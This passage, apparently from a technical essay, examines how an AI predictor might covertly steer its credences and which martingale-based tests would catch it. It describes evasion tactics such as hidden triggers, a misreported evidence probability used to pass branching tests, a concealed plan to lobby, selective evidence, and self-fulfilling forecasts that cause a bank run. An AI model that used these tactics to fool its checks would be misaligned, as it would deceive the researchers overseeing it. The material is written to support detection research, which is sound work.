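The simplest method mixes the target into every update. Where conditioning on evidence $E$ would give $P_0(A \mid E)$, the predictor adopts

$$P_1(A) = (1-\lambda)\,P_0(A \mid E) + \lambda \pi^*.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the target and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. The predictor can pass static checks by adjusting its other probabilities to match. If conditioning gives A a probability of 0.6 and the pull raises it to 0.63, the predictor multiplies the probability of every outcome in which A is true by 0.63/0.6, and the probability of every outcome in which A is false by 0.37/0.4. The resulting probabilities are nonnegative and still add up to one, so the predictor is statically coherent, however many questions a researcher asks.

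The pull does show up in the average. Write $p$ for today's credence in A. By the law of total probability, the conditioned credences average to $p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_0[P_1(A)] = (1-\lambda)p + \lambda\pi^*, \qquad \mathbb{E}_0[P_1(A)] - p = \lambda(\pi^* - p).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\pi^* = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, the expected change is +0.06. In the running example, where E has a probability of 0.4, conditioning would move the credence to 0.6 after E and to 0.1 otherwise. The pulled predictor moves to 0.63 or 0.18 instead, which averages 0.36. Neither credence looks suspicious alone. But if a researcher repeats the branching test from each new state, using the probabilities the copies assign in that state, the average credence rises to 0.414 after two steps and about 0.69 after ten.

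Under the formula, the expected change is zero when $p$ equals $\pi^*$, so a branching test will find nothing on those claims. The expected change is positive when $p$ is below $\pi^*$ and negative when it is above, so averaging over claims on both sides of the target can make the drifts cancel. Plotting the expected change against the present credence is more informative, because a pull produces a straight line that slopes downward and crosses zero at the target. Statistical tests on recorded forecasts are used to detect similar patterns.

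Such a line doesn't prove there is a goal behind it. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) lists the same formula as "cognitive noise", where people who process news imperfectly fall back on a default credence, typically 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. A drift toward 0.5 on every topic is therefore weak evidence of steering, while a drift toward 0.9 on one politically sensitive topic is harder to explain as noise.

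Bohren and Hauser's "partisan bias" is another steering formula, which raises the conditioned credence to a power below one. With a power of 0.8, 0.6 becomes 0.66 and 0.1 becomes 0.16, for an average of 0.36, almost the same effect as the pull has in this example.

### Explaining the pull away

Like the opening example's move to 0.7 or 0.2, the pull can look like correct updating to someone who doesn't know the predictor's probability for E. Bohren and Hauser prove that, with two possible answers, an updating rule is equivalent to Bayesian updating on some wrong model of the evidence if the starting credence lies strictly between the lowest and highest credences the rule can produce. The pulled predictor meets this condition because 0.30 lies between 0.18 and 0.63. Its updates would be correct if E had a probability of about 0.27. With a $\lambda$ above 0.25, the credence would rise whichever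 news arrived, so no model of the evidence could produce the same updates.

The predictor can therefore cheat on the branching test by reporting a probability of 0.27 for E instead of 0.4 and adjusting its answers about what E would show. The average of its later credences is then $0.27 \times 0.63 + 0.73 \times 0.18 \approx 0.30$, so it passes. But its forecast of E is now bad, which the researcher can discover by counting how often E happens.

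Bohren and Hauser also show that an updating rule by itself usually fits many wrong models of the evidence, and that adding a forecast of one's later beliefs narrows these to one, or to none if the forecast doesn't average to the present credence. People who accurately forecast their own bias can therefore fit a single coherent model only if the bias doesn't change their average later belief, and a partisan bias always changes it. In the self-forecast test, a predictor that includes its bias in the forecast will answer 0.30 for today and 0.36 for later, and fail. One that leaves the bias out, deliberately or not, will answer 0.30 twice, and only its later credences can reveal the bias.

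Some biases do leave the average alone. Bohren and Hauser describe a linear rule in which a person moves some multiple $\alpha$ of the distance that conditioning requires. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the rule gives 0.45 or 0.20, the underreaction that Huttegger's measure of error penalized earlier. With $\alpha = 1.2$ the predictor overreacts, moving to 0.66 or 0.06, and

$$0.4 \times 0.66 + 0.6 \times 0.06 = 0.30.$$

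The overreacting predictor passes the branching test, and its self-forecast matches its present credence. But overreacting can help it steer. If a user will act on A only at a credence of at least 0.65, a predictor that conditions correctly never gets the user to act, while the overreacting one gets the user to act 40% of the time.

A researcher can catch this by comparing each copy's credence separately with the model's earlier conditional credence. The credence after E is 0.66, but the model earlier gave 0.6 conditional on E, and averaging over the copies hides this difference.

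### Distortions that wait

A predictor can condition correctly for now and start steering later. If the steering starts next week, a branching test over tomorrow's evidence won't detect it. To detect it, the researcher has to extend the branches past the start date, and the copies of the predictor have to believe that the date has arrived.

A trigger makes the search harder. Suppose that a certain phrase has nothing to do with A and that the predictor gives it a 5% chance of appearing in tomorrow's documents. If it appears, the predictor will answer 0.90; otherwise it will stay at 0.30. The average is

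$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.33.$$

Changes in a prompt's wording could easily produce a gap of 0.03. A researcher who suspects this phrase can run a much better test by giving it to a copy of the predictor and comparing the copy's credence of 0.90 with the 0.30 that the predictor gave when supposing the phrase would appear. But if the trigger is something that never occurs in tests, such as a sign that a real customer is using the system, the predictor passes every branching test.

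A self-forecast test catches a predictor that reports the trigger, because its two answers, 0.30 and 0.33, differ. Such a gap can still be rational if the predictor expects a distortion, as Briggs argued. The test misses a predictor that hides the trigger or has no information about a trigger installed in training. Comparing later answers with earlier ones can catch these predictors, but only if the trigger occurs during the comparison.

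A more thorough deception passes every test. The predictor can treat the phrase as evidence for A, starting at 0.33 and moving to 0.90 if the phrase appears or to 0.30 if it doesn't. Its expected future credence now equals its current 0.33, and each move is what conditioning requires given the supposed link between the phrase and A. The only flaw is that the link doesn't exist, which a researcher could show by checking how often A is true when the phrase appears.

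### Choosing what evidence appears

A predictor that updates perfectly can still influence people through its choice of evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts exactly when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start with a credence of 0.3 in guilt. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the results fully and honestly.

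Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor wins the most convictions with an investigation that always implicates a guilty defendant and implicates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Of 100 defendants, this implicates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result therefore raises the judge's credence in guilt to 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The other 40 are certainly innocent. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

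The martingale property holds throughout:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts only if their credence reaches a threshold. A credence of 1 would be no more useful than 0.5, so the best design makes a credence of 0.5 as likely as possible and offsets it with credences of 0. If the judge instead imposed a sentence proportional to the credence, the expected sentence would be the same under every design.

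Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any set of later credences that averages to the present one can come from some investigation. To produce a credence $\mu_s$ in guilt with probability $\tau_s$, starting from $\mu_0$, the prosecutor needs a result that occurs with probability $\mu_s \tau_s / \mu_0$ when the defendant is guilty and $(1-\mu_s)\tau_s/(1-\mu_0)$ when the defendant is innocent. For the incriminating result, these are $0.5 \times 0.6/0.3 = 1$ and $0.5 \times 0.6/0.7 = 3/7$. Because the later credences still average to the present one, a test based on the average can't detect this kind of persuasion. An AI system that chooses which documents to retrieve or which experiments to recommend could persuade in the same way.

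The example depends on the requirement of honest reporting. As *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes, if the prosecutor could say anything, the judge would ignore the prosecutor and always acquit. Selective reporting moves the average only when the recipient fails to account for it. If the prosecutor hid every result that clears the defendant, and the judge mistakenly treated silence as no evidence, the judge's credence would average 0.42.

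### Biasing one's own inquiry

The same limit applies to people who choose their own evidence. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Bernhard Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this can't work for people who know they are doing it. He calls an inquiry biased toward a claim if the investigator's evidence for the claim will, on average, be stronger afterwards. Readers who expect a believer's book to contain impressive arguments should already have allowed for them, so the book will raise their credence only if its arguments are better than expected, and will lower it if they are worse.

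A related trick is to ask a loyal friend to say something only if you are popular, but then you can infer from the friend's silence that you are not.

Salow sets some cases aside. In one, someone asks a friend to compliment them next year, when they will have forgotten the request. In another, people exploit their own irrationality, for instance by printing the case against a claim in Comic Sans, which biases their verdict but doesn't change the evidence. In a third, the investigator's own actions are evidence, and this case matters more for a predictor that can act.

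Some theories of evidence leave another loophole. Suppose that seeing a red wall gives you conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall under red light gives you no evidence either way and leaves you unable to tell that you lack it. You could then ask the friend to paint a white wall red if you are popular and to shine a red light on it if you aren't. Looking at the wall could raise your confidence that you are popular but never lower it. Salow thinks this is absurd and concludes that such theories are wrong, and that people must always be able to tell from their evidence what that evidence is. Without that principle, a branching test could no longer rely on its list of possible evidence, because a copy in the "no evidence" branch would learn nothing about which branch it was in.

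### Stopping when the answer is convenient

A predictor that can't choose the evidence may still be able to choose when to stop collecting it. Suppose it starts at 0.30, conditions correctly on each new piece of evidence, and stops as soon as its credence reaches 0.9. Let $r$ be the probability that it ever gets there. Stopping can't change the expected final credence, just as no rule for leaving a fair game can make the game profitable, so that expectation is still 0.30. The final credence is at least 0.9 if the predictor reaches its threshold and at least 0 if it doesn't. Therefore

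$$0.30 \ge 0.9\,r, \qquad r \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

For a starting credence $p$ and a threshold $t$ above it, the limit is $p/t$. The prosecutor's 60% equals this limit, since $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. A prosecutor who published everything and closed the investigation the first time the judge's credence reached 0.5 would also get convictions in 60% of cases, if evidence about guilt arrived in small enough steps and would eventually settle the question.

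A predictor's gain from this depends on the threshold. If it continued until the evidence settled the question, it would end up certain of A 30% of the time. Stopping at 0.9 produces the target credence at most 33.3% of the time, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. Stopping at 0.5 can produce it up to 60% of the time. The extra cases are claims that more evidence would have refuted.

Salow discusses a coin that might be fair or biased toward heads. An investigator who tosses it until heads outnumber tails will certainly succeed eventually, but this doesn't guarantee evidence of bias, because a small lead after many tosses can favour fairness. If the biased coin would land heads 60% of the time, a first toss of heads favours bias by only 1.2 to 1, while 50 heads and 49 tails favour fairness by about 6 to 1.

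In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the transcript of a forum around the Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage, P. Armitage agreed that Bayesian posteriors don't depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against them. If an investigator deliberately stopped once the results were far enough from a hypothesis, he objected, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". If the prior is correct, the credence itself isn't misleading, because 90% of the claims that stop at exactly 0.9 should be true. But an audience could still be wrong about how the credence reached 0.9 and how further evidence would probably have changed it.

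The protection depends on the predictor stopping in real time. Schervish and colleagues discuss reflection when the "later" moment is not a stopping time, meaning that the agent can't recognize it when it arrives. For instance, let "later" mean whichever of today and tomorrow has the higher credence in A. Nobody can tell today whether today will be the peak. In the running example, the peak credence is 0.6 if E turns up and today's 0.30 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.42 even though the predictor conditions perfectly. A predictor that publishes only its highest past credence therefore breaks the rule in what it publishes, and a researcher who compares first credences with peak credences will wrongly conclude that honest predictors are steering.

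### Making the claim come true

Let A be the claim that a client will sign a contract. The chance is 0.30 if the predictor leaves the client alone and 0.80 if it lobbies by email. A predictor that already intends to lobby, and takes its own plan into account, should give A a credence of 0.80 today, and it expects to give 0.80 later. Its answers are coherent and accurate, and it passes all three tests. If it is still deciding and thinks it equally likely to lobby or not, its credence should be 0.55, which is the average of the 0.80 or 0.30 it will give once it decides.

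A predictor that conceals its plan can report 0.30 as both its current credence and its expected later credence. It also passes a branching test if its copies conceal the plan, since they can update exactly as a predictor with no plan would. Outcomes give evidence of the steering, because clients sign 80% of the contracts to which the predictor gave a 30% chance. Comparing its self-forecasts with its later credences can also reveal the steering, but only if the later credences reflect the lobbying or its results.

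For some claims, publishing the forecast is the action. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as common whenever predictions concern people. It distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to push the environment toward a particular outcome. These two aims can lead to the same forecast, as an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, makes clear. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability $p$ of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability becomes

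$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

If the AI publishes a 30% chance of a bank run, the probability becomes 24.6%, so the forecast is wrong as soon as people read it. But if it publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability becomes the published number. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and treat them as a standard of honesty. An AI that publishes any of the three will hold the same credence after publication as before, so it passes the martingale test, even though its choice of forecast can set the chance of a bank run at 10% or at 90%.

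Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve this. Oesterheld and colleagues study proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe, as long as the forecasts don't affect the outcome. Under one of these, the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.52 here, while 10% and 90% each have 0.82, because an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is close to 0 or 1. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the AI's expected score rises to 0.892, the highest available. An AI that only maximized its score would therefore cause a bank run and exaggerate the danger. A martingale test could detect the exaggeration if the AI answered honestly after publishing, because its credence would then be 0.054 below the published forecast. The test would miss the decision to cause the run,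 which creates no such gap.

An honest predictor can also fail the martingale test. Suppose that a forecast of at least 50% for a traffic jam diverts so many drivers that the chance drops to 20%, while any lower forecast leaves the chance at 80%. No published number can be correct, so the predictor will fail the test whatever it publishes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma. The paper's remedy is a conditional forecast, which here would give a 20% chance of a jam if the published forecast is high and an 80% chance if it is low. Both probabilities can be right, but observers can check only the one for the forecast that the predictor actually publishes.

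Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base their Scientist AI proposal on a related distinction. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but it shouldn't choose answers for their effects. They try to ensure this by never rewarding the predictor in training for what happens after it answers. Focusing on training makes sense because, in the bank-run example, a published 90% looks the same whether the AI picked it to cause a run or arrived at it without any preference.

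### Starting from a tilted prior

A predictor can also do all its steering before the first question. Suppose its evidence supports 0.30 for A, but it reports 0.50 from the start and adjusts everything else to fit. In the running example, E has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and about 0.23 if A is false. From a prior of 0.50, the predictor should therefore give E a probability of 0.514, moving to 0.778 if E turns up and to 0.206 if it doesn't. The average is

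$$0.514 \times 0.778 + 0.486 \times 0.206 = 0.50.$$

It passes the static checks and the branching test, and its forecast of its own future beliefs is correct when judged by its current beliefs. The predictor in the opening example would also have passed if it had used its second prior from the start.

Bohren and Hauser make a similar point about people. In a coherent model, an optimistic prior has to come with an equally optimistic forecast of later beliefs, so the optimism cancels out when the two are compared.

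Real evidence can still expose a tilted prior. If E actually occurs in 40% of cases, the tilted predictor's later credences average 0.435, well below 0.50, because they drift away from the target and toward what the evidence supports. A researcher who looks only for drift toward the target, which is what a pulled predictor shows, will miss a tilted prior. To maintain a tilt as evidence keeps arriving, the predictor must either start with a very strong tilt or go back to distorting its updates.

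### Rigged learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalized several of these problems in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an agent that has to learn what its goal should be while it is already acting. The goal is given by a reward function, the rule that scores how well the agent has done. If some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others, the agent has a reason to steer its learning toward the easy ones.

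In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. They call a process unriggable if, from any point on, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The agent's expected reward function is then a martingale under every policy.

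The phrase "under every possible course of action" matters because a test that takes one plan for granted can miss rigging. If the child has already decided to ask the mother, the child can be certain of "banker" both today and tomorrow, and the test finds no violation. To detect rigging, a researcher has to compare what the child would expect to learn under each plan. A difference between plans is suspicious when the claim concerns something the agent is supposed to be finding out. Such a difference is expected when the agent's actions really do affect whether the claim is true, as they may with whether a client signs.

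Rigging can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every reward function. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function, the child still asks her, because it then scores 9 instead of the 1 available by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function. They also trained agents in a small grid world based on the example. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and an agent that hadn't asked treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. The agent learned never to ask. It went straight for the money and estimated its score at 4.9 points, but its score under the correct reward function was −0.1. An agent that acted on what the mother would have said got 0.9.

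The stronger condition is that learning be uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward function $R$ depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, and that the agent's history of actions and observations $h$ merely gives it information about that:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, asking either one reveals the same fact. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is still unriggable, because each parent will say "banker" with probability 1/2, but it is no longer uninfluenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of a different career depending on whom they ask, and no single fact about that environment can make both conclusions right.

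Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 either way, so the swap doesn't change the expected reward function. The agent will choose the swap, which reverses its goal whichever side it plays, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

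Against this background, Armstrong and colleagues' equivalence result is weaker than it may first sound. They prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every complete history. Because an agent that maximizes expected reward responds only to that average, the two processes lead to the same best behaviour. With the four equally likely combinations, for example, the equivalent process assigns half of each reward function when the parents disagree. When both say "banker", it assigns one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father agrees, and the average over the two possibilities is exactly the banker's reward:

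$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B.$$

So a process that passes the martingale test is indistinguishable, on average, from one that only discovers facts, but those "facts" may be reward functions that nobody had in mind. The theorem guarantees that some such description exists, much as a biased update can look like correct conditioning on some invented model of the evidence.

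### Means, spreads and the world

The branching and self-forecast tests detect changes in the mean of a predictor's future credences. Overreaction, selected evidence and early stopping change only the spread around that mean, but this is enough to influence any decision that depends on a credence crossing a threshold. An anticipated action or a self-fulfilling forecast changes the world, and an accurate credence changes with it. A tilted prior moves the present credence and the expected later one together. In the table, "passes" assumes that the predictor conditions correctly apart from the pattern named, and that it knows how its evidence was selected.

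| Steering pattern | Static checks | Branching test | Self-forecast test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward a fixed target | Passes | Fails by $\lambda(\pi^* - p)$ | Fails if admitted; otherwise only later answers can reveal it |
| Overreaction around today's credence | Passes | Passes on the average, fails branch by branch | Passes |
| Distortion after a delay or trigger | Passes | Fails only if some branch sets it off | Fails if admitted; otherwise only later answers can reveal it |
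| Choosing which evidence to gather or show | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping at a wanted credence | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Acting to make the claim true, anticipated | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Acting to make the claim true, concealed | Passes | Passes if the copies also conceal it | Only later answers can reveal it |
| Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
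| Reporting from a tilted prior | Passes | Passes | Passes |

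## Statistical tests on recorded forecasts by people, algorithms and markets

Researchers can't copy a human forecaster and give each copy different news. Those who study people or markets usually have only a record of the credences given at different times and of what eventually happened. Recorded-sequence tests need only this record, and they don't require anyone to judge how informative a piece of news was.

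Augenblick and Rabin begin with an imaginary forecaster, Abigail. Her credence that the Republicans will win the next presidential election starts at 35%, rises to 54% and then 78% after two shocking revelations, and drops to 44% after an economic forecast. An outsider may not know whether the revelations justified those jumps, but can still compare the size of the swings with the fall in Abigail's uncertainty. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is $0.19^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.34^2 \approx 0.209$. Her uncertainty, $\pi(1-\pi)$ for a credence $\pi$, has risen from 0.228 to 0.246. Her excess movement so far, which is her movement minus the reduction in her uncertainty, is about 0.228.

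### Why movement should match learning

For a single step from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$, excess movement is the squared change minus the reduction in uncertainty. Multiplying out the terms gives

$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2 - \big[\pi_t(1-\pi_t) - \pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big] = (2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1}).$$

If the martingale property holds, $\pi_t - \pi_{t+1}$ averages zero from any starting point. The factor $2\pi_t - 1$ depends only on the present credence, so the product also averages zero. Adding up the steps shows that expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty over any period. If the series continues until the claim is settled, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement is $\pi_0(1-\pi_0)$.

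Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other. The claim that both land heads has a prior of 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 1/2, and the second coin then moves it to 1 or 0. Either way, the total movement is $1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16$. If the first coin lands tails, the credence falls to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. Each case happens half the time, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals $1/4 \times 3/4$.

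The average movement would be the same if the evidence arrived differently. Suppose a friend looks at both coins and reveals only whether A is true. The credence then rises to 1 a quarter of the time, a movement of 9/16, and otherwise falls to 0, a movement of 1/16, so the average is again 3/16.

It is essential to square each change in belief before adding them up. If researchers added up the absolute changes instead, the total for a Bayesian who received enough tiny pieces of news could exceed any limit they set.

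The formula also shows that excess movement is positive on average if credences tend to move toward 1/2, the point of greatest uncertainty, and negative if they tend to move away from it. The first factor is zero when a credence is exactly 1/2, so the test can't detect a bias in movements that start there. If every forecast in a dataset started at 1/2 and moved to 3/4, the forecasts would violate the martingale property, but excess movement would be zero.

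### How much movement is too much

A single series of forecasts can be enough to reject Bayesian updating. For a Bayesian forecaster with a prior of 1/2, expected total movement is 0.25. Movement is never negative, so if it exceeded 5 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 0.25. A researcher who sees movement above 5 can therefore reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level.

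Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by limiting how much movement can vary, and to about 2.07 by another argument. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Movement exceeds 2.07 if a credence goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.1, back to 0.9 and to 0.1 again, because $0.16 + 3 \times 0.64 = 2.08$. A Bayesian at 0.9 can fall to 0.1 with probability up to 1/9, so one such swing would prove little.

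There is no similar cutoff for too little movement. Suppose a candidate will win unless they make a gaffe, the campaign is very long, the daily risk is very small, and the overall chance of winning is 1/2. Half the time there is no gaffe, and a Bayesian's credence in a win rises from 1/2 to 1 in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero. One calm series is therefore no evidence of bad updating, but a large group of them can be. If a Bayesian produces 200 independent series that start at 1/2 and run until the claims are settled, their combined movement will lie between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time.

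These limits are cautious because they allow for worst-case evidence. For practical use, Augenblick and Rabin average the excess movement of individual steps across many series and test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The test relies on a normal approximation, which would fail in the long campaign because it has thousands of tiny steps in the same direction. They therefore recommend the test only when total movement in the dataset is at least 3. They also divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction. This ratio should be close to 1 for a Bayesian, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

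### Volunteers, a baseball algorithm and a betting exchange

In the 2019 manuscript of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin apply the test to three datasets.

| | Geopolitical forecasters | FanGraphs baseball algorithm | Betfair prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2011–2014 | 2006–2010 | 2006–2014 |
| Recorded credences | 593,218 | about 926,000 | about 7.4 million |
| Events | 291 | 11,753 | 286,257 |
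| Mean excess movement per step | +0.0137 | −0.00022 | +0.00036 |
| Movement divided by uncertainty reduction | 1.20 | 0.931 | 1.046 |

All three averages differ from zero by more than chance would explain, although with millions of observations even a trivial departure will do so.

The geopolitical forecasts came from 3,408 volunteers in a forecasting tournament. The organisers recruited them through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, paid them for taking part but not for accuracy, and encouraged them to update their forecasts. The volunteers moved their credences about 20% too much for what they learned. Random error in recording credences also adds movement, but it could explain this result only if its standard deviation were about 0.13 for credences near 0.5, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

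Excess movement also seems to be a stable trait. Forecasters' excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.23 with their excess movement in the second half, and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. Excess movement doesn't measure which outcomes forecasters hoped for, because it stays the same if every claim is replaced with its opposite. For example, it can't distinguish a drift toward "the government will fall" from a drift toward "the government will survive".

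FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, apparently from how often teams in similar situations have won. For example, when Kevin Kouzmanoff of the San Diego Padres tied a 2008 game with a home run, the algorithm raised its estimate of the team's chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Overall, its estimates moved about 7% less than they should have.

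Augenblick and Rabin suggest several reasons why a sensible algorithm might fail the test. The game may have changed since the algorithm's data were collected, or the algorithm's categories may be so narrow that they contain few past games. The algorithm can also discard useful information. Suppose a team wins every game in which it leads 2–0, but only 75% of the games in which it leads 2–1. If the team leads 2–0 and the opponent then scores, an algorithm that uses only the current score will lower its forecast from 100% to 75%, even though the earlier 2–0 lead still implies a win. This algorithm is not built to favor either team, so failing the test is not by itself a sign of a hidden goal.

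The forgetful algorithm may also be well calibrated, meaning that teams to which it gives a 75% chance win 75% of the time. Calibration is measured by comparing credences with outcomes, and excess movement by comparing them with later credences. In Augenblick and Rabin's extreme example, a forecaster remembers only the latest piece of evidence. Each forecast is correct given that evidence, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the credences keep swinging.

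The third dataset comes from Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against each other on sports events. Augenblick and Rabin treat the prices during a game as the market's credences, keeping only the first transaction in each minute to reduce noise. Movement was 4.6% too high, but only 1.2% too high after they removed very small trades. The ratio then ranged from 0.99 for basketball to 1.16 for American football across the five sports. The market seems to have updated better than the volunteers. However, the two are not directly comparable, because a price combines many people's beliefs with their willingness to take risks.

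### Weak news and strong news

Betfair prices moved too much early in the games and too little near the end, and these two errors nearly cancel in the overall result. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) suggest in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that this happens because people treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker.

Augenblick and colleagues first tested this in an experiment where they controlled the evidence. In its simplest version, 500 people started with a credence of 1/2 in each of two possibilities, then saw a signal that pointed to the true one with a known probability $p$. A Bayesian's credence in the possibility the signal pointed to would then be $p$. Earlier experiments had mostly used signals with $p$ of at least 0.6 and had mostly found underreaction. This one included weaker signals, and people overreacted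 when $p$ was below 0.6 and underreacted when it was above about 0.67. With the weakest signals, people behaved as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was.

The researchers fit these results with a formula in which a signal of strength $S$ has a perceived strength of

$$\hat S = 0.88\, S^{0.76}.$$

If $S$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, the formula puts the switch from overreaction to underreaction at $p = 0.64$, which matches their estimate. People would treat a signal that is right 51% of the time as if it were right about 52% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time as if it were right 83% of the time. Participants who could buy signals also bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Overreaction and underreaction were both larger among people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning.

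The excess-movement test would not have detected any errors in the simplest version of this experiment, because everyone started at 1/2. The researchers could measure the errors only because they knew the correct answers. They didn't know the correct answers for the market data, so they used the time left before the outcome as a rough guide to the strength of the news. For example, today's news is weak evidence about the level of the S&P 500 stock index in three months, but strong evidence about its level tomorrow.

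Augenblick and colleagues then compared movement with uncertainty reduction at different times before the outcome, using more than 5 million sports bets and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500. Movement was higher than uncertainty reduction early on and lower close to the outcome. In the options market, the switch happened about two weeks before expiry. For a Bayesian, a graph of average movement against average uncertainty reduction would be a line through zero with a slope of 1. The line they found started above zero and had a slope below 1, as their theory predicts. Option prices are harder to interpret because they also reflect investors' attitudes to risk, but the sports bets and the experiment show the same pattern.

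### Choosing what to multiply by

The test of excess movement belongs to a large family. If the martingale property holds, then for any function $f$ of the credences recorded so far,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\pi_0, \dots, \pi_t)\,(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1})\big] = 0.$$

A forecaster's past credences should not help to predict the next change in credence. Each choice of $f$ tests for a particular kind of predictability. Setting $f = 1$ tests whether credences drift up or down on average, and $f = \pi_{t-1} - \pi_t$ tests whether each change tends to continue or reverse the previous one. Setting $f = 2\pi_t - 1$ gives excess movement.

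Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known faults and found that no single test was best for every purpose. In one simulation, forecasters received a series of signals that were each right 75% of the time, and overreacted by raising the strength of each signal, expressed as odds, to the power 1.2. With 100 series, the excess-movement test rejected Bayesian updating 62% of the time, compared with 14% for the best of the tests based on earlier changes and 3% for the test for average drift. But when forecasters updated correctly from a starting credence of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, the drift test rejected 52% of the time and the excess-movement test only 6%.

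A predictor that steers toward a target drifts in one direction, so excess movement is a poor test for steering. Augenblick and Rabin suggest in a footnote that setting $f = \pi_t - \pi^*$ would probably be better at detecting "motivated beliefs toward a known $\pi^*$". They didn't use this statistic, because it requires knowing which outcome a forecaster might want.

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues, another member of the family, is the slope of a line that predicts how much a credence will change, given its starting value.

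### Three statistics and one pull

Suppose a predictor follows the pull rule with strength $\lambda = 0.1$ and target $\pi^* = 0.9$. Its expected change from a credence $\pi$ is $0.1(0.9 - \pi)$. A quarter of its recorded forecasts are 0.3 and the rest are 0.7. The expected change is +0.06 from 0.3 and +0.02 from 0.7, so the predictor drifts toward its target from both.

Excess movement averages $(-0.4)(-0.06) = 0.024$ for the forecasts at 0.3 and $(0.4)(-0.02) = -0.008$ for those at 0.7. The overall average is

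$$0.25 \times 0.024 + 0.75 \times (-0.008) = 0.$$

The test finds nothing because the forecasts at 0.3 move toward 1/2 and those at 0.7 move away from it.

The slope of the changes works better. It is $(0.02 - 0.06)/(0.7 - 0.3) = -0.1$, which is $-\lambda$. Under the pull rule the slope is $-\lambda$ whatever the target, so it shows that credences are being pulled but doesn't identify the target. Simple overreaction would also tend to produce a negative slope, because later evidence tends to bring back credences that earlier news pushed too high or too low.

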